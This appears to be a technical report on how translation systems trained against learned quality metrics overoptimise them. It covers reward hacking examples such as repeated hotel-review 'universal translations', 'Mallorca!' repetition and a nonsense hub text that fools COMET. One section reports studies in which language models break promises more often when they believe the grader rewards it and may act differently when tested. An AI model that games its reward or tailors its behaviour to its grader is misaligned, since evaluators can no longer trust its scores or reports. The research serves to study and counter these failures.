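# Overoptimisation of learned quality metrics: penalties and rules compared with changes to the reward model

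## Learned quality metrics and how systems are trained against them

A learned quality metric is a model trained on people's ratings of outputs, such as translations or chatbot answers, to score similar outputs. Researchers first built such metrics to compare systems. Human judgement remains the most reliable test of a translation, but Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, note that new models now appear every month, too often for regular human studies to keep up.

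A metric that can score any translation can also be used to train a translation system. The system produces translations, the metric scores them, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind that scored well. A metric used this way is called a reward model, and the system being trained is called the policy. Translation quality often improves at first. But the metric only approximates human judgement, and with enough optimisation the policy produces translations that score higher than they should. The score then keeps rising while the translations get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

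Machine translation is convenient for studying the problem because the field has so much human data. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition between systems, and WMT (2026) lists human ratings from every edition between 2008 and 2025.

### How people rate translations

In direct assessment (DA), a rater reads a translation and gives it a single score from 0 to 100. Most raters are non-experts, and some are stricter than others, so researchers often standardise each rater's scores before averaging them. A variant of DA became WMT's protocol in 2017. Newer protocols have since replaced it, but according to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), DA scores are still the most abundant source of training data for learned metrics. They cover nearly 50 language pairs.

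Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scores a translation by a weighted sum of its errors. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, professional translators read each segment in the context of its document, highlight every error (up to five) and label it with a category and a severity. A minor error adds 1 point, a major error adds 5, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled for its errors to be separated scores 25. A sentence with one major error, such as a mistranslated verb, and two minor ones, such as clumsy phrases, would score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, where 0 is perfect. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart.

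DA and MQM ratings can disagree badly. When Freitag and colleagues re-rated the English–German systems of the 2020 competition using MQM, a human translation that WMT's own ratings had placed last of ten came third, behind two other human translations. Most automatic metrics agreed better with the MQM ranking than WMT's human scores did. A metric trained on DA therefore learns partly from the ratings of people who miss errors a professional would mark. MQM data would be better for training, but it is expensive, and Juraska and colleagues list only seven language pairs for which WMT has any.

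A third protocol, error span annotation (ESA), falls between the two. Raters mark the errors and their severity, then choose an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves. WMT introduced ESA in 2024 and in 2026 used a contrastive form, which shows the rater three systems' outputs at once. No protocol removes the noise in the ratings. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten annotators with degree-level English scored the same 651 translations out of 100, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.57 points.

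### From word overlap to learned metrics

The older metrics compare a system's output with a reference translation written by a person, and use no human ratings. BLEU counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters. Both take little computation and are easy to inspect. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) explained in *BLEURT* that such metrics respond only to wording, so a correct paraphrase of the reference can score poorly.

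BLEURT was an early answer. Sellam and colleagues took BERT, a language model with a general knowledge of English text, gave it a reference and a candidate side by side, and trained it to output the human rating. Because ratings were scarce, they first trained it on about 6.5 million artificially altered sentences, some with words missing or replaced. COMET, from Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, added the source text. A multilingual language model turns the source, the translation and the reference into one vector each. The metric then compares the vectors, through their products and differences, and a small network maps the result to a score. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared distance from the human scores:

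L = (1/N) Σᵢ ( f(xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) − hᵢ )²

Here x is the source, y the translation, z the reference and h the human score. The loss includes only translations that people rated, so the metric's scores for any others are extrapolations.

Quality estimation (QE) predicts the human score from x and y, without the reference z. CometKiwi is the QE counterpart of COMET. Google's MetricX family uses one model to score translations with or without a reference. Juraska and colleagues train it in two stages, first on DA scores and then on a mixture of DA and MQM scores. They also add synthetic examples of failures that are rare in WMT data, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

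In 2020, Rei and colleagues reported a rank correlation with human preferences on English–German of 0.398 for a COMET model trained on MQM data, against 0.248 for BLEU. The WMT results for 2026, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces, look quite different. The last column of the table below averages one measure of agreement with human raters on single segments and one on whole systems.

| Metric | What it reads besides the translation | Trained to predict human ratings | Agreement, WMT 2026 |
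|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general language model used as a judge | source | no | 0.830 |
| chrF | reference | no | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | yes | 0.736 |
| spBLEU, a BLEU variant that counts word pieces | reference | no | 0.725 |
| xCOMET-XXL, a larger COMET that also marks errors | source and reference | yes | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi-22 | source | yes | 0.575 |

In a 2026 comparison, a character-counting formula that predates the neural metrics slightly outperformed COMET-22. The references were partly machine-made, which might have distorted the comparison, but a similar result had appeared a year earlier with references that professionals wrote from scratch. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that chrF and two other untrained metrics outperformed the trained ones on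 single segments. They called the result surprising and did not explain it. One plausible cause is the age of the training data. The WMT ratings used to train COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 date from 2017 to 2019, and Sellam and colleagues had already warned that a metric trained on one generation of systems may fail to separate the best systems of a later one. Training a system against a metric causes the same kind of drift faster, because every update moves the policy further from the translations that people rated.

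### Five ways a metric steers a system

The simplest method leaves the translation model's weights alone. In best-of-n reranking, the model samples n candidate translations of a source x, the QE metric scores each one, and the system outputs the winner:

ŷ = argmax r(x, y), over y in {y₁, …, yₙ}

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also picks from a pool, but with a reference-based metric u. Having no real reference, it uses the other candidates as stand-ins. Each candidate's score is its average similarity to the pool, so the winner is the translation closest to a consensus:

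ŷ = argmax (1/n) Σⱼ u(yⱼ, y)

MBR compares every pair of candidates. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 candidates per sentence, so best-of-n needs 100 metric calls and MBR needs 10,000.

Both methods can select translations that score well on the metric but are no better for readers. Ramos and colleagues found that MBR decoding improved scores on neural metrics but not on word-overlap metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautions that its automatic ranking might place systems that use either technique too high. The harm is limited, however, because both methods can only choose among translations that the unmodified model produces.

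Training removes that ceiling. The aim is now to change the policy p so that its average output scores well, in other words to maximise the expected reward E[ r(x, y) ] over translations y that the policy itself samples. Minimum risk training is one of the older procedures for this. It draws a set S of candidates for each source, assigns each a loss Δ(y) that is low when the metric's score is high, and minimises the average loss under the policy's own probabilities, rescaled to sum to one within the set:

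risk = Σ Q(y | x) · Δ(y), with Q(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α

Both sums are over S, and the exponent α sets how sharply Q concentrates on the most likely candidates. The risk falls only when probability moves from high-loss candidates to low-loss ones.

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) gets a similar effect from ordinary supervised training. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, ran it as a loop:

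1. Draw a batch of source sentences (1,024 in their experiments).
2. Sample k candidate translations of each from the current policy (they used k = 8).
3. Score the candidates with the reward model and keep only the best one, y⁺ = argmax r(x, yⱼ).
4. Fine-tune the policy on the pairs (x, y⁺) as if people had written them, and return to step 1.

This method extends best-of-n by training the policy on the translations it selects. If an overrated translation is selected, the next round's policy produces more like it, and those compete for selection in turn. He et al. observed this spread directly, with kinds of error that were rare early in training surging later.

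The newest of the five, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), learns from the losers as well. For each source the policy samples a group of G candidates, and each candidate's reward becomes an advantage, its distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation:

Aₖ = ( rₖ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose four candidates receive rewards of −2, −3, −3 and −4. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of −2.9, −3.0, −3.0 and −3.1 give exactly the same advantages, so when candidates score close together, a tiny error in the metric affects the policy as much as a large difference in reward. The absolute level of the rewards does not matter either, so if all four translations are bad, training still reinforces the one with the highest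 score.

GRPO does contain two brakes. With ρₖ for the ratio between a candidate's probability under the current policy and under the policy that sampled it, the objective is the average over the group of

min( ρₖAₖ, clip(ρₖ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₖ ) − β · KL

The clipping removes the incentive to move a candidate's probability far in a single update. The last term penalises KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained translation models this way with groups of eight, ε = 0.2 and β = 0.01.

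### Why the reward is usually a QE model

A QE reward needs only the source sentence, whereas a reference-based reward also needs a human translation of it. Text in one language is far easier to find than text with a translation. In their high-resource experiments, He and colleagues used 2 million translated sentence pairs for supervised training, then only 85,000 untranslated sentences for the feedback stage. For many smaller languages, QE is the only possible reward. Liu and colleagues were in this position when they wanted to improve translation across 101 languages, because they had little besides source text. A reference-based reward also inherits any mistakes in the references, as Ramos and colleagues point out.

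The evidence is mixed on how much accuracy a metric loses without a reference. The reference-free CometKiwi-22 has the lowest agreement in the table above, well below COMET-22, although both were trained on the same ratings. But Juraska and colleagues tested a single MetricX-25 model with and without references and found little difference. On English–German segments, it agreed with human raters on 55.45% of pairwise comparisons with the reference and 54.83% without it. The average loss seems small for a strong modern metric, but averages over ordinary system outputs are a weak guide to what happens under optimisation, which favours the unusual outputs that a metric misjudges.

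### Overoptimisation and three families of countermeasure

Let R(t) be the policy's average proxy score, the score from the reward model, after t steps of training, and let Q(t) be the average quality of its translations as people would judge them. Overoptimisation is the period of training in which R(t) still rises while Q(t) falls. If both are rising, the policy is not overoptimised, even if Q(t) rises more slowly and the proxy score is inflated. Q(t) is expensive to measure directly, so most experiments estimate it with another metric.

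The remedies differ in where they intervene. A heuristic countermeasure corrects the score after the reward model has produced it, by means of a rule, a penalty, a cap or an extra check, and leaves the model itself as it was. He and colleagues' rule is typical:

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) − P if y is in the wrong language or of implausible length, and r(x, y) otherwise

An optimisation limit leaves the score unchanged and restricts how far the policy can optimise against it. Early stopping and the KL term in GRPO are examples. A structural countermeasure changes the reward model: its training data, its architecture, the number of models that share the scoring, or whether it is updated as the policy changes. MetricX's developers took a structural measure in advance by including synthetic failures in its training data.

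Some methods fit both categories, most obviously adding a second metric to the reward. This can be seen as an outside check on an unchanged model or as a new reward model with two parts. This report classifies such methods by whether the added metric is learned. Rules and word-overlap scores such as chrF count as heuristic, because their behaviour is fixed and anyone can see what they reward. Combinations of learned reward models count as structural, because the second model has its own blind spots and the result depends on whether they overlap with those of the first.

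Some methods are still hard to classify. Liu and colleagues add two terms to a MetricX reward, one for whether the output is in the requested language and one for whether its words correspond to those of the source. Both terms rely on neural networks, but neither network was trained on human ratings of quality, and MetricX itself stays unchanged, so the method counts as heuristic. The KL term has the form of a penalty, but it belongs with the optimisation limits because it penalises distance from the starting model regardless of what the translation looks like.

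## Why the score rises while quality falls

A learned metric's score for a translation equals the translation's true quality plus an error, which is positive when the metric overrates the translation and negative when it underrates it. Across a large, ordinary sample the errors mostly cancel out, so a metric that is often wrong about single sentences can still rank systems fairly well. The errors no longer cancel when a system samples many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Between two equally good candidates, the one with the more positive error always scores higher, so the translation the system keeps, though probably good, is probably also overrated.

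Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out what this costs in the simplest case. Suppose that quality X and error Z are independent, average zero and follow bell curves. The expected quality of a candidate with score s is then

E[ X | score = s ] = s · Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

If the errors vary as much as the quality does, a candidate that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better translation on average, so errors of this kind can never cause overoptimisation, however strong the selection. Quality falls only if the highest scores go to worse translations. That can happen if huge errors are more common than a bell curve allows (heavy-tailed errors), or if a particular kind of bad output reliably gets a large positive error (an exploit).

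### How an exploit takes over

RAFT, which trains the policy on the best of k candidates for each sentence, shows how fast an exploit can spread. Suppose that one output in 100 contains an exploit, that the exploit always outscores honest translations, and that k = 8, as in He and colleagues' experiments. An honest translation wins only if all eight candidates are honest, which has a probability of 0.99⁸, or about 92%. The exploit makes up the other 8% of the selected data. If the policy reproduces that share, the next round starts from 8% instead of 1%, and the same calculation gives 47%. The round after that gives 99%. From a starting share p, the share after t rounds is

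1 − (1 − p)^(kᵗ)

The table adds invented scores to the example. Honest translations have a quality of 80 and score 80, while the exploit has a quality of 20 and scores 95.

| Rounds of training | Outputs with the exploit | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 80.2 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 81.2 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 47.4% | 87.1 | 51.5 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 94.9 | 20.3 |

In real training the honest translations improve too, which can hide the problem from someone who checks quality after only one round. If the honest translations gain 5 points in each round, average quality rises from 79.4 to 80.0 in the first round and then drops to about 57 in the second.

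While an exploit is rare, each round multiplies its share of outputs by almost k, so starting rare does little to stop it from spreading. An exploit that starts in one output in 10,000 reaches 5% of outputs after three rounds, 34% after four and 96% after five. If it started 100 times rarer, it would reach these shares only about two rounds later.

The calculation makes simplifying assumptions, most of which overstate how fast an exploit would spread. Real exploits do not always score highest, and one that scored no better than translations without it would not spread at all. A single round of fine-tuning also moves the policy only part of the way towards the selected data. Some exploits may work only for certain source sentences, so their share would level off once they dominated the translations of those sentences. By chance, an exploit with a frequency of one in 10,000 would also be missing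 from more than 40% of batches of 8,192 outputs (1,024 sentences with eight candidates each). Still, the late surge of rare errors that He and colleagues observed fits the calculated pattern.

GRPO has no step that discards the losers, but it favours exploits in a similar way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much a behaviour gains from each batch:

gain in log-weight = c · π · Ā

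Here π is the share of samples that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage and c is a constant of the training recipe. If the behaviour scores g standard deviations above the alternatives, its average advantage is (1 − π)g, so the gain is proportional to g · π · (1 − π). The gain is small while the behaviour is rare, largest when half the samples show it, and small again once nearly all do. The report's data cover the alignment-related behaviour of language models across 318 training runs. The share at the start of reinforcement learning helped predict the outcome, but the share and the scoring advantage together predicted it better. For a translation metric, this suggests that a risk assessment needs to measure both how often exploits appear in the starting model's output and how far the metric overrates them.

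### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of overoptimisation. Buying enough human judgements to trace the whole curve would have been too expensive, so they used a model in place of people. They defined true quality as the score given by a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. In each pair of answers to ordinary written instructions, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and recorded its proxy and gold scores along the way. For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from which GRPO derives.

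They measured optimisation by the distance d between the optimised policy and the starting one, defined as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, a formula gives the divergence directly:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing among 8 candidates gives a KL divergence of 1.2 from the starting policy, choosing among 1,000 gives 5.9, and choosing among 60,000 gives 10.0. Each further step away requires several times as many candidates.

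Two simple curves fitted the average gold score, measured relative to the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the gain from optimisation and β how quickly that gain wears off. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/2β for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The policy has lost everything it gained by twice the peak distance under best-of-n, or about 2.7 times under reinforcement learning. The proxy score, meanwhile, kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

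The curves show averages, which reveal little about individual outputs. One of the prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). With 100, it was an answer about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). With 30,000, it was one about a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. A few bad selections therefore do not show that a system's average gold score has passed its peak.

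A larger reward model delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same for every size of proxy, while β fell as the proxy grew. Because β is in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a small drop in β can move the peak a lot. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move it from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. For languages with few human ratings, repeated training on the same ratings may therefore not make up for the shortage.

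The size of the policy made less difference. A policy of 6 billion parameters started out better than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n are hard to compare by distance, because reinforcement learning moved much further for the same gain. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

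Adding a KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without the penalty. Gao and colleagues compared the effect to early stopping. The penalised policies also had higher proxy scores at each distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers warned that these results might depend heavily on their training settings.

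The design is limited because the gold model's judgements were perfectly consistent, while translation raters disagree with one another and miss errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Training on real human ratings may therefore give worse results than their curves suggest.

Later work supports the general pattern, though not every part of the curve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence, in which the proxy tracks quality early in training and stops doing so under strong optimisation. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a similar divergence in a language model trained on legal questions. The proxy score climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, but the measure of correct answers stayed near zero throughout, with no initial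 rise. This is probably because Sahoo and Shenk's reward contained no information about correctness, whereas Gao and colleagues' proxies had learned something about quality, so optimising them improved quality at first.

### Two causes of a misleading score

Sahoo and Shenk's experiment clearly illustrates a flaw that is present in a reward before training starts. Their reward was a fixed formula that added up points for legal citations, legal jargon and length. They used it to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with GRPO, and then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because answers were missing. The model gave a properly formatted answer 90% of the time before training and 11% afterwards. The formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, which would not fit within the limit of 256 tokens (word pieces). The model's responses grew until they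 filled the limit, and the answer had to come last. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had run out of room. Either way, the flaw could have been found without training a model, because the formula would already have given a long non-answer a high score.

Learned metrics can have the same kind of flaw. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to prefer long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Length predicts quality in the training data but doesn't cause it, so a policy can raise its score by writing longer answers that are no more informative. Wang and colleagues trace such flaws to compression. A reward model reduces accuracy, tone and much else to one number, so very different outputs can receive the same score. In translation, a faithful sentence and a fluent one with the wrong meaning might score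 the same.

The other cause appears only as the policy changes. A reward model may be accurate on the outputs that people rated, and on everything the starting policy produces, yet fail on new kinds of output. For example, longer answers might be better within the range that the raters saw, and the reward model would correctly score them higher there. If it continues the trend beyond that range, it will overrate answers that are far too long. Its weights have not changed, but it has become less accurate because the policy now produces different answers. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments, and so most of β, to this second cause. Ordinary noise in the scores would explain why the proxy exaggerates the gain, but not why the gold score eventually falls.

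People can find many of the original flaws before training begins by rating the starting policy's highest-scoring outputs, but they cannot find the later flaws this way because the outputs that would expose them do not exist yet. An exploit that appears in one in 10,000 of the starting policy's outputs is strictly an original flaw, but an ordinary test set would probably miss it, so it would look new when training made it common.

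How often the starting policy already produces an exploit also affects how well remedies work, particularly limits on how far the policy may move. In the RAFT example, going from 1% exploits to 99.4% produces a KL divergence of only about 4.5, if nothing else about the policy changes. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates produces 5.9, so a limit loose enough to allow that would also allow the policy to produce the exploit every time. Staying close to the starting policy protects well against outputs that policy almost never produces, but much less well against bad outputs it already produces occasionally.

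Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements has the opposite profile. Gao and colleagues estimated its benefit for a policy that travels a total distance d, with k equally spaced reward models trained along the way. The final gold score rises by

β · d · log k

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the researchers expected it to fail once the rounds became too short. In this estimate, retraining reduces the decline that β describes, but it does not recover the quality lost from the outset to noise or a misleading correlation. New judgements would have the same flaw if, for example, the raters preferred fluent mistranslations.

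### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

Exploits spread because training makes high-scoring outputs more common, whatever produced them. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. In 2026 several groups began to measure whether training pushes models towards deliberate manipulation.

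Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. Meinke's example of hacking without seeking is a well-known game-playing system that steered a boat in circles to collect points but had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking, if it behaves well because it expects to be caught otherwise. Such a model might behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

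In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on opposing sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If the model's behaviour depends only on the task or the promise, both copies should act the same way, so the gap between them shows how much the grader's supposed preferences affect that behaviour.

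The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The grader's influence also grew across 14 coding evaluations that used trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little during training. This control suggests that the later versions had become more responsive to graders in particular and were not simply absorbing the documents better.

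The finding may not hold for every model. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The variety of the training tasks may explain the difference between o3 and Olmo 3, but this is still a guess. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more diverse, because guessing what the grader will reward works in every task, while any particular trick works only in some. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could be used to test such arguments.

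If variety in tasks and graders does matter, a model trained only to translate, against a single metric, is unlikely to develop reward-seeking, because a trick that fools the metric is as useful to it as any understanding of graders would be. The spread of such tricks better explains the model's failures, and researchers can test countermeasures without investigating what the policy has learned about its grader.

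The case is less clear for general-purpose language models, which now do much translation work and may have been trained by reinforcement learning on many other tasks. A model that already adapts its output to its grader's likely preferences might produce exploits more often from the start, which would shorten the early rounds in the RAFT calculation. It might also translate more carefully when it detects a test. Both possibilities remain untested for translation, since Højmark and colleagues studied coding and honesty.

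## Which bad translations learned metrics score highly

A direct way to find bad translations that a metric scores highly is to train a translation model to maximise the metric, then read its output. Yan, Wang and colleagues did this with six metrics in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023). They first trained models on human translations, in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. They then fine-tuned the models with minimum risk training, using one metric at a time as the reward and 12 candidate translations per sentence.

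Three of the metrics, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, were trained on human ratings. UniTE resembles COMET but can also score a translation without the source. The other three, BLEU, BERTScore and BARTScore, use no ratings. BERTScore compares the output with the reference using word vectors from a pretrained language model, so a synonym can count as a match. BARTScore is the probability that BART, a text-generating model, assigns to the output given the source or the reference.

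The table shows English–German results at the step where the rewarded metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Metric used as the reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
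| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7% | −39.1% | −4.3% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

Training against COMET or UniTE lowered BLEU somewhat, which might only mean that the models had learned to paraphrase. Paraphrasing cannot explain the 100% loss from training against BLEURT. That model had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences it produced the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and its helpful staff, and for another 386 it produced a version that differs by one capital letter. The German is also faulty, since it twice contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful". Yet the text scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123", 0.90 when the reference was "a", and 0.83 when the reference was a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations.

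BARTScore gave high scores to repetitions of a single word. The German–English model trained to maximise it often produced nothing but "Mallorca!" over and over, and its two most frequent outputs differed only in how many times they repeated it.

The damage depended on the language direction. Training with BARTScore lowered the other metrics' scores in all six directions, but training with BLEURT did so only for translation out of English. For translation into English, COMET and UniTE rose along with BLEURT. The English–German failure came late, with BLEURT peaking after 5,750 steps, compared with 550 for COMET training. Early in the BLEURT run, COMET and UniTE were still improving and only BLEU and BERTScore had begun to fall, so a team checking progress with COMET then would have seen nothing wrong.

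### Two proposed causes and two remedies

Yan and colleagues traced the hotel text to the training corpus, which contains many similar hotel reviews. The translation model can easily produce sentences that are frequent in the corpus, even when they are unrelated to the source. This explains well why the model learned this exploit, but less well why BLEURT overrates the text. The researchers suspect that BLEURT's training data have a similar bias, which the artificial sentences in the data might have amplified, but they did not retrain BLEURT on more balanced data to check. They attribute the BARTScore failure to the metric's design, which gives high scores to text that is easy to generate.

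They tried two remedies on the English–German BLEURT model. One mixes the ordinary training loss, which makes the human translation more probable word by word, into the objective:

L = λ · L(minimum risk) + (1 − λ) · L(ordinary)

The collapse disappeared as the share of the ordinary loss grew. At λ = 0.4 or 0.6, the learned metrics rose and the other metrics held steady. This remedy leaves BLEURT unchanged and limits optimisation, because the ordinary loss keeps pulling the policy back towards human translations. It therefore needs a human translation of every training sentence, so it cannot be used where there are none, which is where QE rewards are most useful.

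The other remedy averages BLEURT with a second metric. Yan and colleagues tried BERTScore, a heuristic countermeasure, and COMET, a structural one. Both pairings prevented the collapse. To confirm this, the researchers measured the entropy of the outputs on the test set, where p is the share of the test set that receives a given output:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The entropy was 6.58 for the model trained against BLEURT alone, about what 96 equally common sentences would give. With either pairing it was 11.55, the same as for the human translations. But 11.55 is the highest possible value for 3,003 sentences (log₂ 3,003), and any model that never repeats a sentence reaches it, however bad its translations are. Better evidence is that COMET and UniTE scores rose by about 14.5% when the reward combined BLEURT and COMET, although that model was trained to raise its COMET score. No people rated the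 outputs, so the experiment shows that pairing removes universal translations but doesn't show how good the new translations were.

### Wrong numbers and names

A wrong year in a fluent sentence is much harder to notice than a hotel review in the wrong place. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that COMET often misses such errors. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence, working between English and German, and used MBR decoding with different metrics to choose among them. In one German sentence, a musician leaves his band in 1970. chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, selected a translation with the right year, but COMET selected one with 1980.

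A manual check found that about 4.5% of numbers were wrong when BLEU or chrF++ was used to choose the translation, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for a 2021 version trained on MQM ratings. Using COMET also led to more errors in people's names.

To see why, Amrhein and Sennrich altered one detail at a time in a human translation and measured how far its average COMET score against the 100 samples fell. Changing an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.232 on average, changing a name by 0.068 and changing a number by only 0.037. Replacing a single digit lowered it by 0.024 in English and 0.011 in German. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so a translation with a wrong year and slightly better phrasing can easily score higher than a correct one. A changed noun still lowered the score about five times as much as a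 changed number when the researchers instead compared machine translations with two human references. The samples are worse than real references and differ from one another, but they are probably not the whole explanation.

Errors like these may have been too rare in COMET's training data. Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by adding about 61,000 translations with damaged numbers or names, each with a lowered score, to the 640,000 original examples. This helped only partly. For English–German, the match between numbers in the chosen translations and those in the source rose from 89.1% to 90.2%, still below chrF++'s 93.4%. They suggest that XLM-R, the pretrained language model inside COMET, represents different numbers so similarly that a small amount of further training cannot separate them.

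CometKiwi, which is newer than the 2020 metric, has the same weakness. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) reports a test of CometKiwi on 1,850 pairs of English–Greek translations, one correct and one with an inserted error. CometKiwi preferred the correct translation in 94.5% of all pairs but in only 72% of those with a wrong date or time. Five general-purpose language encoders, none of them built to judge translations, preferred the correct one in 93% to 100% of the date and time pairs. Since some encoders can detect such differences, the cause may lie partly in XLM-R itself or in how CometKiwi's training changed it.

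*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested two stronger metrics, xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, less directly. It kept the translation fixed and swapped names in the reference. A metric that uses the source should score the translation higher with the correct reference, but xCOMET scored it higher with the altered one in 27% of cases and MetricX in 23%. With the fewest swaps, the rates were 38% and 30%. These rates may be too high, because the language model that wrote the altered references probably also made them more like the machine translations in other ways. The alterations raised chrF by 43 points on average, far more than a few changed names should.

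### Where the flaws come from

The failures so far have at least four different origins, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Learned metrics can score a bad translation too highly when their training data contains nothing like it. The simplest case is an empty output. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* reports that CometKiwi gave empty German–English translations an average score of 0.537, compared with 0.794 for a commercial system's translations. Eight of that system's 550 translations scored lower than an empty output would have. Presumably the training data included no empty outputs that raters had scored zero.

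The most extreme example comes from *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, in which Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) searched for one text that COMET-22 would overrate whatever the source. They first adjusted one of the vectors that COMET compares until it scored well with about 2,000 different sources and references. A second model turned this vector into a Japanese sentence. They then replaced the sentence's tokens one at a time with whichever of the 250,000 tokens in COMET's vocabulary raised the average score most.

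The result mixes several scripts and means nothing. On new English–Japanese test sentences it averaged 79.1 out of 100, while translations from M2M100, an older multilingual system, averaged 71.4. The fluent sentence from the middle of the search reached only 61.3. On chrF, the nonsense scored 2.7 and the M2M100 translations scored 21.4. A translation model would almost never produce such a jumble by chance, so the hotel review is probably the greater danger in practice.

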